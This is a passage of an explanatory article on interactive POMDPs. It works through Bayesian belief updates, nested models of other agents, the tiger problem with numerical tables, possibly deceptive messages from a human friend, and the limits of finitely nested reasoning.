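# Interactive POMDPs: planning with nested beliefs about other agents, their messages and their possible deception

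## Deciding under uncertainty when other agents are present

An interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or I-POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent choosing actions over time while uncertain about the world and the other agents in it. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) introduced it by extending an older model of a single decision maker. The agent assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and to what the other agents believe, want and can do, and uses both to plan. In the 2005 version, agents learned about each other only by observing. *How to Do Things with Words* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2020) added messages, which need not be truthful.

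The 2020 paper opens with an example about a friend called Joe. You are about to leave your hotel in Palo Alto, and you expect a temperature of about 60 degrees Fahrenheit, give or take 5. Joe checks the weather and tells you it is 45. You have reason to doubt him, because 45 is well below the range you expected. He may be sincere but wrong because his app is showing the weather in Chicago, or he may be a prankster. If he is putting on shorts and a t-shirt as he speaks, his clothes are better evidence of the temperature than what he tells you.

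The single-agent theory can handle an inaccurate thermometer well. Joe, however, may want you to overdress, so to interpret what he tells you, you need some idea of what he believes and what he stands to gain.

### The single-agent model

The thermometer case is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot in an office building whose wheels sometimes overshoot and whose sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. A POMDP consists of:

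- a set of states of the world, $S$, and a set of actions, $A$;
- transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a set of possible observations, $\Omega$, and observation probabilities $O(s',a,o)$, the chance of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to $s'$;
- rewards $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Discounting is equivalent to the process ending with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step.

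Since the agent cannot see the state, it acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states. Unlike a single best guess, a belief includes the agent's uncertainty, which can affect what it should do. For example, a robot that is probably on the fourth floor but might be on the seventh should perhaps look for a sign before it does anything else. If the agent has updated its belief correctly, it does not need to keep a record of past actions and observations, because further detail about them would not improve its estimate of the current state.

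Bayes' rule does the updating. The new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability times the probability that the hypothesis gave to the evidence. In a POMDP the agent's own action may have changed the world in the meantime, so the old belief $b$ first passes through the transition probabilities:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(o\mid a,b)}$$

The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, and it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

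Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four cells. The third is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look identical. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way with probability 0.1, and an agent that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. Suppose the agent starts with equal probabilities on the three ordinary cells, moves east, and does not find the goal. Its belief over the four cells is now 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. Another move east without finding the goal raises the probability of the last cell to 0.736. The agent has seen only ordinary cells, but it has a fair idea of where it is because not finding the goal was informative.

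### The tiger problem

Most of the literature on I-POMDPs borrows its running example from a 1998 paper. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. It can open either door or listen. It gains 10 for finding the prize, loses 100 for meeting the tiger and loses 1 each time it listens. Once a door opens, the tiger goes behind a door at random and the problem starts again. In the original, the agent hears the growl from the correct side with probability 0.85. Gmytrasiewicz lowers this to 0.6, so the evidence builds up more slowly.

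With no information the agent gives probability 0.5 to each side. It listens and hears a growl from the left. That had probability 0.6 if the tiger is on the left and 0.4 if it is on the right, so the probability of "left" becomes

$$\frac{0.6\times0.5}{0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.5}=0.6.$$

A second growl from the left gives a belief of $0.36/(0.36+0.16)=0.69$, and $n$ such growls in a row give $0.6^n/(0.6^n+0.4^n)$. The last column applies the original payoffs to each belief.

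| Growls from the left, in a row | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected payoff of opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45.0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | −34.0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | −23.8 |
| 3 | 0.77 | −15.1 |
| 4 | 0.83 | −8.1 |
| 5 | 0.88 | −2.8 |
| 6 | 0.92 | +1.1 |
| 7 | 0.94 | +3.9 |

(The fourth belief is really 0.835; Gmytrasiewicz prints 0.83.)

Each growl from the left multiplies the odds on "left" by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each growl from the right divides them by 1.5, so only the difference in the counts matters. With a hearing accuracy of 0.85, the multiplier is about 5.7, and two growls from the same side are enough for a belief of 0.97. The best long-run policy in the original problem is therefore to listen until one side is two growls ahead. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0.65, the required lead rose to five growls.

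### What a belief is worth

An agent gets no reward for being well informed. A belief has value because of what the agent can go on to do with it, and the following equation, named after Richard Bellman, makes that exact:

$$U(b)=\max_{a}\Big\{\sum_{s}b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{o}P(o\mid a,b)\,U(b_{a,o})\Big\}$$

Here $b_{a,o}$ is the belief the agent would hold after doing $a$ and observing $o$. The value of a belief is the expected immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted expected value of the belief it leads to.

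If an agent with one action left assigns probability $p$ to the tiger being behind the left door, opening the right door is worth $10p-100(1-p)$ and listening is worth −1. The two are equal at $p=0.9$, so the agent opens a door only if it is more than 90 per cent sure where the tiger is. If it hears each growl from the correct side with probability 0.6, reaching that threshold takes six growls in a row from the same side. Certainty about the tiger's location is worth 10, and any belief between 0.1 and 0.9 is worth −1.

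Now suppose the planner has two actions left, with no discounting, and after five growls from the left it believes with probability 0.88 that the tiger is there. If it opens the right door immediately, its expected reward is −2.8. The tiger's position is then unknown again, so its best second action is to listen, for another −1 and a total of −3.8. If it listens first, it hears a sixth growl from the left with probability 0.58 and can then open the right door for an expected reward of 1.1. Otherwise its belief drops to 0.83 and its best action is to listen again. This plan is worth about −0.8, including the −1 for the first listen. The planner therefore chooses to listen, even though listening doesn't change what is behind the doors and the planner has no special rule for gathering information. Listening is valuable because it can improve the next action, and the messages introduced later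 are valuable for the same reason.

### Predicting another agent

Suppose a second agent is at the doors. By convention, $i$ is the agent whose reasoning we follow and $j$ is the agent that $i$ has to predict. If $j$ opens a door, the tiger moves, and everything $i$ has heard is out of date. So $i$ wants to know what $j$ will do next, which depends on what $j$ has heard and what $j$ wants.

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) traces its study to Premack and Woodruff's 1978 work on a chimpanzee. Game theorists had already met the problem of reasoning about others' beliefs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered two competing firms, neither of which knows the other's costs. What the first firm should do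 depends on what it thinks the second firm's payoffs are, on what it thinks the second firm thinks the first firm's payoffs are, and so on without end.

To handle the regress of beliefs about beliefs, Harsanyi combined everything private about a player into one object, its type. A type fixes the player's payoffs and its beliefs, including its beliefs about the other players. Nature is then modeled as drawing each player from a population of possible types. Every player knows its own type and has only probabilities for everyone else's. The types still contain the regress, but nobody has to write it out one layer at a time. In most of Harsanyi's paper, this approach relies on all the players knowing the same distribution from which nature draws them.

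Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi borrow the word "type" to mean an agent's beliefs together with its frame. The frame is everything else that determines the agent's best action: its rewards, possible actions, sensors and picture of how the world works. Joe's type would include his beliefs about the temperature, and his frame would include the quality of his app and how much he enjoys a prank.

A type still has to yield a prediction. One could assume that $j$ always takes its best action, but real agents slip, and an observer's estimate of their payoffs is never exact. The usual remedy is softmax choice, for which Gmytrasiewicz cites McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. If $\theta_j$ is $j$'s type and $U(a)$ is the expected value of action $a$ to an agent of that type, then

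$$P(a_j\mid\theta_j)=\frac{\exp[\lambda U(a_j)]}{\sum_{a}\exp[\lambda U(a)]}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets how strongly $j$ favours actions with higher payoffs. At zero, $j$ chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, $j$ becomes a strict optimiser. Some papers, including *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), divide by a "temperature" instead, so a high temperature means a low $\lambda$. An older rule, due to the psychologist Duncan Luce, made the probability of a choice proportional to its payoff. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) point out in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that this rule breaks down when payoffs are negative, and that adding the same constant to every payoff changes its predictions. Softmax avoids both problems because its exponentials make the choice probabilities depend only on the differences between payoffs.

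In the tiger problem, softmax makes small mistakes more likely than large ones. In this example, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and $j$ has one action left. If $j$ has heard nothing, opening a door is 44 points worse than listening, and softmax gives listening a probability of 0.976 and each door 0.012. If $j$ has heard five growls from the left, opening the right-hand door is only 1.8 points worse than listening, and its probability is 0.46. The probability of opening the left-hand door, where the tiger very likely is, is about 0.0001.

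An observer who sees $j$ open the right door can use the same formula in reverse to infer which type of $j$ probably did so. On these numbers, the $j$ that heard five growls is nearly forty times more likely to open that door than the $j$ that heard none. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) builds on this method, Bayesian inverse planning, which recovers an agent's goals and beliefs by inverting a POMDP of its behaviour. The softness of the rule matters here because a strict optimiser would have listened in either case. An observer who assumed strict optimality would therefore give the act probability zero under both hypotheses, which would leave the posterior undefined under Bayes' rule.

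### Why not treat the other agent as noise?

All this modelling takes a lot of computation. An ordinary POMDP needs less because it can treat $j$ as noise in the transition probabilities, so that a door occasionally opens and the tiger moves without the model representing why. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi tested this on the tiger problem with a hearing accuracy of 0.85. Their noise agent opens each door with probability 0.1 and does nothing with probability 0.8.

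Those figures follow if $i$ has no idea what $j$ believes and spreads its probability evenly over $j$'s possible beliefs. On the last move, $j$'s belief is then above the 0.9 threshold with probability 0.1 and below the 0.1 threshold with probability 0.1. With one step to go, modeling $j$ as noise is therefore exactly right and does not reduce $i$'s expected reward.

Treating $j$ as noise hurts $i$'s performance when more steps remain, because $j$'s behaviour changes over time and the noise model doesn't. In the three-step game, an $i$ that models $j$ can work out that after one round of listening, with two steps left, $j$ will open the left door with probability 0.009, listen with probability 0.966 and open the right door with probability 0.025. The noise model still assigns these actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. This overestimates the chance of $j$ opening a door about sixfold,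 so $i$ distrusts good evidence. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi found that the agent with the explicit model did better in both the two-step and three-step games, with a larger advantage in the three-step game.

Poor hearing makes the loss worse. Suppose hearing accuracy is 0.6 and $i$ assumes a one-in-five chance, before every growl, that the tiger has moved. Its belief that the tiger is on the left then never exceeds 0.83, however many growls it hears from that side, because the assumed disturbances cancel the evidence as fast as it arrives. If $i$ needs a belief of 0.9 to open a door, it will never stop listening. With the disturbance at a steady 3.4 per cent, the figure from the explicit model, its belief passes 0.9 at the seventh growl.

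So far $j$ has only learned things and acted on them, but Joe also reacts to you. Treating him as noise would mean modeling him as a thermometer with a fixed error rate. But Gmytrasiewicz notes that the prank, which sends you out into a 60-degree morning in a warm coat and hat, benefits Joe only if it has no consequences. If he knows that you can get back at him, or never believe him again, you may be able to trust him. If you won't get the chance, you may want to check the temperature yourself. Joe's reliability therefore depends on what he expects you to do, even though he has the same app in both cases. An I-POMDP can represent this because the things you are uncertain about include a model of Joe and his beliefs about you.

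## Interactive states: beliefs about the world and about other agents

An I-POMDP has the same parts as a POMDP, but the agent is uncertain about more. For an agent $i$ facing one other agent $j$, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define it by these components:

- $IS_i=S\times M_j$ is the set of interactive states. Each one pairs a state of the world with a model of $j$.
- $A=A_i\times A_j$ is the set of joint actions, one action for each agent.
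- $T_i(s,a,s')$ gives the transition probabilities, where $a$ is now a joint action.
- $\Omega_i$ is the set of things $i$ may observe, and $O_i(s',a,o_i)$ gives their probabilities. These can depend on what $j$ did.
- $R_i(is,a)$ gives $i$'s rewards.

In the tiger game, one interactive state is "the tiger is on the left, and $j$ gives that a probability of 0.7". If $j$ instead gives it a probability of 0.2, the interactive state is different, even though the tiger is still on the left. With three or more agents, the interactive state contains a model of each of the other agents.

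The rewards may depend on the model of $j$ as well as on the physical state. For example, a prankster might enjoy seeing you walk out in a winter coat, which depends only on the physical state, or might enjoy your believing something false, which is part of the model of you. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi expect that usually only the physical state will matter.

### Models of the other agent

In its most general form, a model of $j$ has three parts: the observations $j$ has had so far, a rule that maps any observation history to probabilities for $j$'s next action, and a description of how the environment supplies $j$ with observations. A model need not give $j$ beliefs or goals, and one that predicts $j$'s actions without them is called subintentional. The simplest subintentional model gives every action the same probability. A finite-state controller, which moves between a few internal states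 and chooses actions based on its current state, can produce more complicated behaviour.

Another subintentional model is fictitious play, in which $i$ assumes that $j$ draws its actions from a fixed but unknown distribution and estimates that distribution by counting $j$'s past actions. *Tutorial on Self-Interested Decision Making in Sequential Multiagent Settings* (Doshi and Rabinovich, 2013) gives an example of how this can fail. Two police patrols each choose whether to enter an area or stay out. Both get 1 if exactly one of them enters, and 0 otherwise. Each starts with a count of 1 for the other entering and 0.5 for the other staying out, so each expects the other to enter and stays out. The counts are now 1 and 1.5, so both enter, then both stay out again, and so on. They always get 0, while their estimates settle towards 50–50. A person watching would notice the alternation within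 a few rounds, but a model with a fixed distribution cannot represent it.

An intentional model, also called a type, assumes that $j$ has beliefs and preferences and acts rationally on them. It is written $\theta_j=\langle b_j,\hat\theta_j\rangle$, where $b_j$ is $j$'s belief and $\hat\theta_j$ is its frame. The frame includes an optimality criterion, which specifies how $j$ weighs future rewards and how many steps ahead it plans. Agent $i$ uses a type to predict $j$'s actions by solving $j$'s decision problem as if $i$ were $j$.

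Different combinations of belief and frame can explain the same action. If $j$ opens the left door, it may want the prize and believe that the tiger is on the right, or it may believe that the tiger is on the left and want to meet it. The first explanation pairs a strange belief with an ordinary frame, the second an ordinary belief with a strange frame, and $i$ can only weigh how likely each is. During the interaction, $j$'s belief changes with everything it observes, but its frame stays the same.

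Since an intentional model contains a belief of $j$'s, and $j$ may have beliefs about $i$, the definition has to start somewhere. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build it from the bottom. Write $\Delta(X)$ for the set of probability distributions over $X$, $SM_j$ for the subintentional models of $j$, and $\mathcal F_j$ for the frames $j$ might have. A type is a belief paired with a frame, so the models of $j$ at the bottom level are

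$$M_{j,0}=SM_j\cup\big(\Delta(S)\times\mathcal F_j\big),$$

and each level $l$ above it adds the types whose beliefs also cover the models of $i$ from the level below:

$$M_{j,l}=M_{j,l-1}\cup\big(\Delta(S\times M_{i,l-1})\times\mathcal F_j\big).$$

The models of $i$ are built in the same way. The set of interactive states for a level-$l$ agent $i$, written $IS_{i,l}$, is $S$ alone at level 0 and $S\times M_{j,l-1}$ at every higher level.

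A level-0 agent has beliefs about the world only. It is an ordinary POMDP agent that treats any other agents as noise. A level-1 agent $i$ has beliefs about the world and about a level-0 agent $j$. At level 2, $i$ has beliefs about a $j$ that may itself have beliefs about $i$. The levels are finite because an endless chain of models would never yield a prediction. The textbook section *Multiagent Framework* warns that a strategic agent should not treat other strategic agents as part of nature. In every finitely nested I-POMDP, however, the lowest-level modeled agent either treats others this way or follows a fixed rule.

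In the 2005 definition, a level-3 agent $i$ can model $j$ as an agent of level 2, 1 or 0, or as one that follows a simple rule. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, keep only the intentional models exactly one level below $i$. This shortens the notation, but it means $i$ cannot be uncertain about how sophisticated $j$ is.

In the tiger game, a level-0 belief is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. Even if $i$ knows $j$'s frame, a level-1 belief needs two curves over $j$'s possible numbers, one for each position of the tiger. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz give two examples in which $i$ has no idea where the tiger is. In the first, both curves are flat, so $i$ doesn't know what $j$ believes either. In the second, the curve for "left" is concentrated on high values of $j$'s number, so $i$ thinks that $j$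 probably knows where the tiger is. Only the second belief gives $i$ good reason to watch which door $j$ chooses.

### Two limits on access to other agents

$T_i$ describes transitions only between states of the world, although an interactive state also contains a model of $j$. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi justify this by assuming that one agent's actions do not directly change another agent's model, an assumption they call model non-manipulability. It rules out an action that directly sets $j$'s probability for "left" to 0.9 or changes $j$'s reward for meeting a tiger. Actions can still change $j$'s beliefs, but only through what $j$ observes, as when $i$ opens a door and $j$ hears it creak.

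The second assumption, model non-observability, is that agents cannot observe each other's models directly. Agent $i$ cannot see the probability $j$ gives to "left" or look up $j$'s payoffs. It can still hear the creak of a door that $j$ has opened and work out what $j$ must have believed.

Even under both assumptions, the modeller can represent $i$ plugging $j$'s ears by including "$j$'s ears are plugged" in the state of the world, where $i$'s actions can change it and $i$ can see it. Gmytrasiewicz also suggests relaxing non-manipulability so that agents can disable each other's sensors or actuators.

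The derivation of the belief update uses non-manipulability to keep $j$'s frame the same from one step to the next. So $i$ can come to think that Joe was a prankster all along, but not that he became one this morning, unless the modeller has made his mood part of the world. Agent $i$ also can't come to believe in a frame that it gave prior probability zero, whatever Joe does, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence.

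### The belief update, factor by factor

After $i$ acts and observes $o_i$, it needs a new probability for every interactive state $is'=(s',\theta_j')$. For an intentional $j$,

$$b_i'(is')=\beta\sum_{is}b_i(is)\sum_{a_j}P(a_j\mid\theta_j)\,T_i(s,a,s')\,O_i(s',a,o_i)\sum_{o_j}O_j(s',a,o_j)\,\tau(b_j,a_j,o_j,b_j')$$

The first sum runs over the earlier interactive states in which $j$ had the same frame as in $is'$, and $\beta$ makes the new probabilities add up to one. Each remaining factor answers a question that $i$ would have to ask anyway:

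- $b_i(is)$ is the prior: how likely was this combination of world and model before the step?
- $P(a_j\mid\theta_j)$ is the predicted action: what would a $j$ of this type have done? In the 2005 paper, $j$'s best actions share the probability equally and all others get zero. The 2020 paper also allows softmax choice.
- $T_i(s,a,s')$ is the world transition: where would the two actions together have taken the world?
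- $O_i(s',a,o_i)$ is the probability of what $i$ observed.
- $O_j(s',a,o_j)$ is the probability of what $j$ may have observed. Since $i$ doesn't know what that was, it adds up the possibilities.
- $\tau(b_j,a_j,o_j,b_j')$ is 1 if a $j$ that held belief $b_j$, did $a_j$ and observed $o_j$ would now hold belief $b_j'$, and 0 otherwise.

To evaluate the last factor, $i$ has to carry out $j$'s belief update. If $j$ also models $i$, that update includes an update of $i$'s beliefs as $j$ imagines them. This nesting continues down to level 0, where the update is the ordinary POMDP update. A subintentional $j$ has no beliefs to revise, so $i$ just adds the new observation to $j$'s history.

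Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz explain why it isn't straightforward to treat interactive states as ordinary states and solve the problem with existing POMDP software. The transition function would have to describe how $j$'s nested beliefs change. Writing it down would require solving $j$'s decision problem first, but the standard methods expect the transition function to be given.

### Two listeners and one tiger

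In an example from Gmytrasiewicz's 2020 paper, no messages have been sent yet, and both agents hear each growl from the correct side with probability 0.6. Both start by assigning probability 0.5 to each side, and each knows that the other does. Both listen, and agent $i$ hears a growl from the left.

With no information, $j$ listens, so the predicted action has probability 1. Nobody opens a door, so the tiger stays where it is. The update therefore depends only on the prior of 0.5 for each position, the probability of the growl $i$ heard, and the probability of the growl $j$ may have heard. The belief of $j$ is 0.6 if it heard the left growl and 0.4 if it heard the right one.

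| Tiger | $j$'s belief in "left" | Prior × $i$'s growl × $j$'s growl | After dividing by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Left | 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Right | 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Right | 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.24 |

The four products add up to 0.5, which is the probability that $i$ hears a growl from the left. The first two rows give "left" a total of 0.6, the same as $i$ would believe if it were alone. As long as $j$ only listens, $i$ learns nothing about the tiger from $j$.

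The new information in the table is how $j$'s belief correlates with the tiger's position. $i$ assigns probability 0.6 to $j$ leaning left given that the tiger is on the left, and 0.4 given that it is on the right. The difference between these probabilities reflects how well informed $i$ thinks $j$ is. If $j$ could hear nothing, they would be equal, and $i$ could learn nothing about the tiger's position from $j$'s later actions.

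Now both listen again, and $i$ hears a second growl from the left. $j$ can now have one of three beliefs: 0.69 after two growls from the left, 0.5 after one from each side, or 0.31 after two from the right. $j$ can reach 0.5 in two ways, so the rows for that belief have two terms.

| Tiger | $j$'s belief in "left" | Old belief × $j$'s growl, then × $i$'s growl | After dividing by 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
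| Left | 0.69 | (0.36 × 0.6) × 0.6 = 0.1296 | 0.25 |
| Left | 0.50 | (0.36 × 0.4 + 0.24 × 0.6) × 0.6 = 0.1728 | 0.33 |
| Left | 0.31 | (0.24 × 0.4) × 0.6 = 0.0576 | 0.11 |
| Right | 0.69 | (0.16 × 0.4) × 0.4 = 0.0256 | 0.05 |
| Right | 0.50 | (0.16 × 0.6 + 0.24 × 0.4) × 0.4 = 0.0768 | 0.15 |
| Right | 0.31 | (0.24 × 0.6) × 0.4 = 0.0576 | 0.11 |

Agent $i$ now believes with probability 0.69 that the tiger is on the left, but it is very uncertain about what $j$ believes. It assigns probability 0.30 to $j$ leaning left, 0.48 to $j$ being undecided and 0.22 to $j$ leaning right. In all three cases $j$ is far from confident enough to open a door, so $i$ can expect it to keep listening.

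For readability, Gmytrasiewicz reduces $j$'s belief in each row of these tables to a single number. But $i$ is a level-2 agent, so $j$'s belief should cover $i$'s belief as well as the tiger. By symmetry, a $j$ that has heard one growl from the left has the beliefs in the first table with the names exchanged. It gives 0.36 to "the tiger is on the left and $i$ is at 0.6", and so on. Each row of $i$'s table would therefore contain a whole table of $j$'s if written in full.

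The predicted action and the world transition matter once $j$ might open a door. In the 2005 version of the game, hearing is 85 per cent accurate and the agents can also hear doors creak. If $j$ opens a door, $i$ hears a creak from that side with probability 0.9. If $j$ listens, $i$ hears silence with probability 0.9 and a false creak from each side with probability 0.05. With three steps remaining, $j$ opens a door only if it is more than 95.5 per cent sure where the tiger is. If $i$ spreads its probability evenly over $j$'s possible beliefs, $i$ therefore gives probability 0.045 to $j$ opening each door.

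If $i$ then hears a creak from the left, Bayes' rule raises the probability that $j$ opened some door from 0.09 to only 0.48, because doors rarely open and false creaks are fairly common. The creak can still change what $i$ does. Suppose $i$ began with a belief of 0.8 that the tiger was on the left, and it hears a growl from the right along with the creak. The tiger may well have moved, so the old evidence counts for less. After a second growl from the right and no further creak, $i$ is about 94 per cent sure that the tiger is on the right, which is above the 90 per cent it needs to open the left door. Without a creak in either round, the same two growls would have left it at 89 per cent.

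### Choosing actions, and what carries over from POMDPs

The Bellman equation looks much as it did for one agent:

$$U(\theta_i)=\max_{a_i}\Big\{\sum_{is}b_i(is)\,ER_i(is,a_i)+\gamma\sum_{o_i}P(o_i\mid a_i,b_i)\,U\big(\langle SE(b_i,a_i,o_i),\hat\theta_i\rangle\big)\Big\}$$

$$ER_i(is,a_i)=\sum_{a_j}R_i(is,a_i,a_j)\,P(a_j\mid m_j)$$

$SE$ is the belief update from the previous pages, and $m_j$ is the model of $j$ in the interactive state $is$. The difference is that $i$ now averages the immediate reward over what $j$ might do.

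In the 2005 game, $j$'s action affects $i$'s payoff only because it can move the tiger. The 2020 game uses a cooperative payoff table. If both agents open the door with the prize, each gets 20, and if both open the tiger's door, each loses 50. If they open different doors, each loses 100. If one opens a door while the other listens, each gets 9 if the door has the prize and loses 101 if it has the tiger. If both listen, each loses 2.

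Suppose $i$ has heard six growls from the left and none from the right, and one step remains. It believes with probability 0.92 that the tiger is on the left. For $i$, opening the right door has an expected payoff of about 0.1 if $j$ listens and −100 if $j$ opens the left door. If $j$ also opens the right door, weighting the payoffs by $i$'s overall belief about the tiger gives 14.4. This is too low if $j$ also needs six growls from the left before opening that door, because it then opens the door only in interactive states where it has heard them. In those states the tiger is on the left with probability 0.99, and the expected payoff is 19.5.

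The Bellman equation handles this correctly because it sums over interactive states, each of which specifies both the tiger's position and a model of $j$. Gmytrasiewicz's worked expression for the value of opening the right door multiplies the probability of the tiger's position by the probability of $j$'s action. This is exact only if $i$ considers the two independent, which it generally does not when $j$ has also been listening. The favourable case is also unlikely in this example, because the probability that $j$ has heard all six growls from the left is only 0.04. If $i$ opens the door, it should therefore expect $j$ not to open it too.

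As in an ordinary POMDP, $i$ can forget its history, because its new belief over interactive states depends only on the previous belief, the last action and the latest observation. A belief about the tiger alone would not be enough. *NestRL* (2026), a method for training AI systems to adapt to human partners, starts from this problem. When both sides adapt, the best action depends on the history of the interaction as well as the current observation, because the history reveals the partner's internal model. Interactive states solve the problem by including that model. The exact update takes too much computation, so *NestRL* trains a network to summarise the history in a short vector, and it trains each level against a fixed set of partners from the level below.

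Value iteration also still converges. This is the method of starting with any bounded guess at $U$, putting it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and repeating with the result. Each round shrinks the largest error by a factor of at least $\gamma$, so there is exactly one solution and the method approaches it from any starting point. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give the number of rounds needed to bring the error down to $\epsilon$ as

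$$N=\left\lceil\frac{\log\big(R_{\max}/\epsilon(1-\gamma)\big)}{\log(1/\gamma)}\right\rceil$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute size. With rewards of up to 100, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.1, this comes to 88 rounds. The 2020 paper has $2R_{\max}$ in the formula, which allows for a worse first guess and makes it 94. Neither number depends on how many levels there are, although the work in each round does.

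Finally, the value function is piecewise linear and convex. A plan that fixes what $i$ will do after every possible series of observations has an expected reward in each interactive state. The plan's value under a belief is the average of these rewards, weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief. The value function takes the value of the best plan at each belief, which gives a surface of flat pieces that curves upwards. For one agent with one step left, the pieces are the three lines for opening the left door, listening and opening the right door. A solver can therefore store a collection of plans instead of a value for each of infinitely many beliefs. Convexity also means that free information about $j$, like free information about the tiger, cannot lower the reward $i$ expects on average.

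### How much the explicit model gains

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare an agent that models $j$ with one that treats $j$ as noise. In the two-step game, the agent that models $j$ does better because it knows how many steps $j$ has left, and $j$ should be slower to open a door when it still has time to listen. Tracking $j$'s beliefs starts to help only in the three-step game.

They make the comparison by plotting value functions, which overstates the gain somewhat. A value function gives the reward an agent expects under its own model, and an agent with a pessimistic model expects less even if it acts just as well. Working through the two-step game with the paper's payoffs shows this. Again $i$ starts with no idea what $j$ believes, and again $j$ needs to be 95.5 per cent sure before it opens a door on the first move. So the true probability that $j$ opens a door is 0.09, while under the noise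 model it is 0.2.

If $i$ is 90 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left, both versions of $i$ plan to listen, then open the right door if the growl comes from the left. The version with the noise model expects to earn 3.0 and the version with the explicit model expects 4.1, but they would in fact earn the same, since they would act identically in front of the same $j$. At 96 per cent the plans differ. The noise model makes waiting look risky, so that version opens the door immediately, for an expected total of 4.6 over the two steps. The version with the explicit model listens first and can expect 5.4, a real gain of about 0.8.

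The three-step policies differ in the same direction. With the noise model, $i$ opens a door at once if it is at least 95.5 per cent sure. With the explicit model, it waits until it is 97.1 per cent sure, because it can trust what it hears in the meantime. With either model, $i$ does worse than an agent alone in the room. The test also favours explicit modelling, since $i$ knows $j$'s payoffs, hearing and number of remaining steps, and is unsure only of $j$'s belief.

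### Other models with several agents

In a decentralised POMDP, several agents also act on partial observations, but they share one reward function, and a central planner computes a joint plan in advance and gives each agent its part. Doshi (2012), in *Decision Making in Complex Multiagent Contexts*, treats this model and the I-POMDP as complementary frameworks. In the example of the two police patrols, a central planner would tell one patrol to enter and the other to stay out, and both would earn 1 in every round. The I-POMDP models the case where the patrols have no such planner and each must predict the other from what it has seen.

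An I-POMDP is meant for agents in the patrols' position, including those whose interests conflict or who are unsure what the others want. It can also describe agents with a shared reward, as in the 2020 tiger game, but each agent still chooses the best response to its own model of its partner instead of following a team plan. If that model is wrong, the pair can do worse than if one planner had chosen for both.

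A partially observable stochastic game describes the whole interaction from outside, specifying the states and every agent's actions, observations and rewards. Doshi and Rabinovich's tutorial classifies both decentralised POMDPs and I-POMDPs under this model. A decentralised POMDP is such a game with a common reward. An I-POMDP takes one player's view of the game and adds that player's prior over what the others are like, which the outside description lacks.

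Game theorists usually solve a game by looking for an equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. According to the Doshi and Rabinovich tutorial, this requires the players to know that all of them are rational, that all know this, that all know that all know it, and so on, with a similar chain for their rewards or for the probabilities of those rewards. Agent $i$ in an I-POMDP needs only its own prior, which no other agent has to share or know about. This prior may give the real $j$ zero probability.

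## Where nested beliefs stop, and the equilibrium alternative

A finite-level agent always leaves some possible opponents out of its prior. A level-$l$ agent assumes that everyone else is at level $l-1$ or below. If $i$ and $j$ are both at level 2, $i$ has given the real $j$ probability zero, and no evidence can raise it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi accept that such an agent may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. At level 3, $i$ could represent this $j$, but not a $j$ at level 3.

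Removing the limit does not work either. If $i$ predicts $j$ by running $j$'s decision procedure, and $j$ does the same for $i$, the two procedures keep calling each other and never return an answer.

When beliefs are infinitely nested, a computer can only approximate the belief update and the best plan, however fast it is. No program can correctly predict the next action of every agent, because an agent could run the program on itself and then do the opposite. The program would either be wrong or never answer. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this difficulty to the halting problem, the result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish. They credit Binmore (1990) with pointing out that any agent a computer can run may therefore play suboptimally, and Nachbar and Zame (1996) with proving it.

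Work on deception, including that of Alon and colleagues, counts the layers by depth of mentalising, or DoM, which starts at −1. An agent at DoM($k$) corresponds to one at level $k+1$:

| Whom the agent models | Level | DoM |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | −1 |
| Agents that model nobody | 1 | 0 |
| Agents that model agents that model nobody | 2 | 1 |
| Agents with one layer more than that | 3 | 2 |

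The match is loosest in the first row, because a level-0 agent still plans using its beliefs about the world, while a DoM(−1) agent may just react by a fixed rule.

### Strategies that are best replies to each other

Game theorists usually deal with the regress by looking for an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply to the other players' strategies, and we can check this without working through each layer of what $i$ thinks $j$ thinks.

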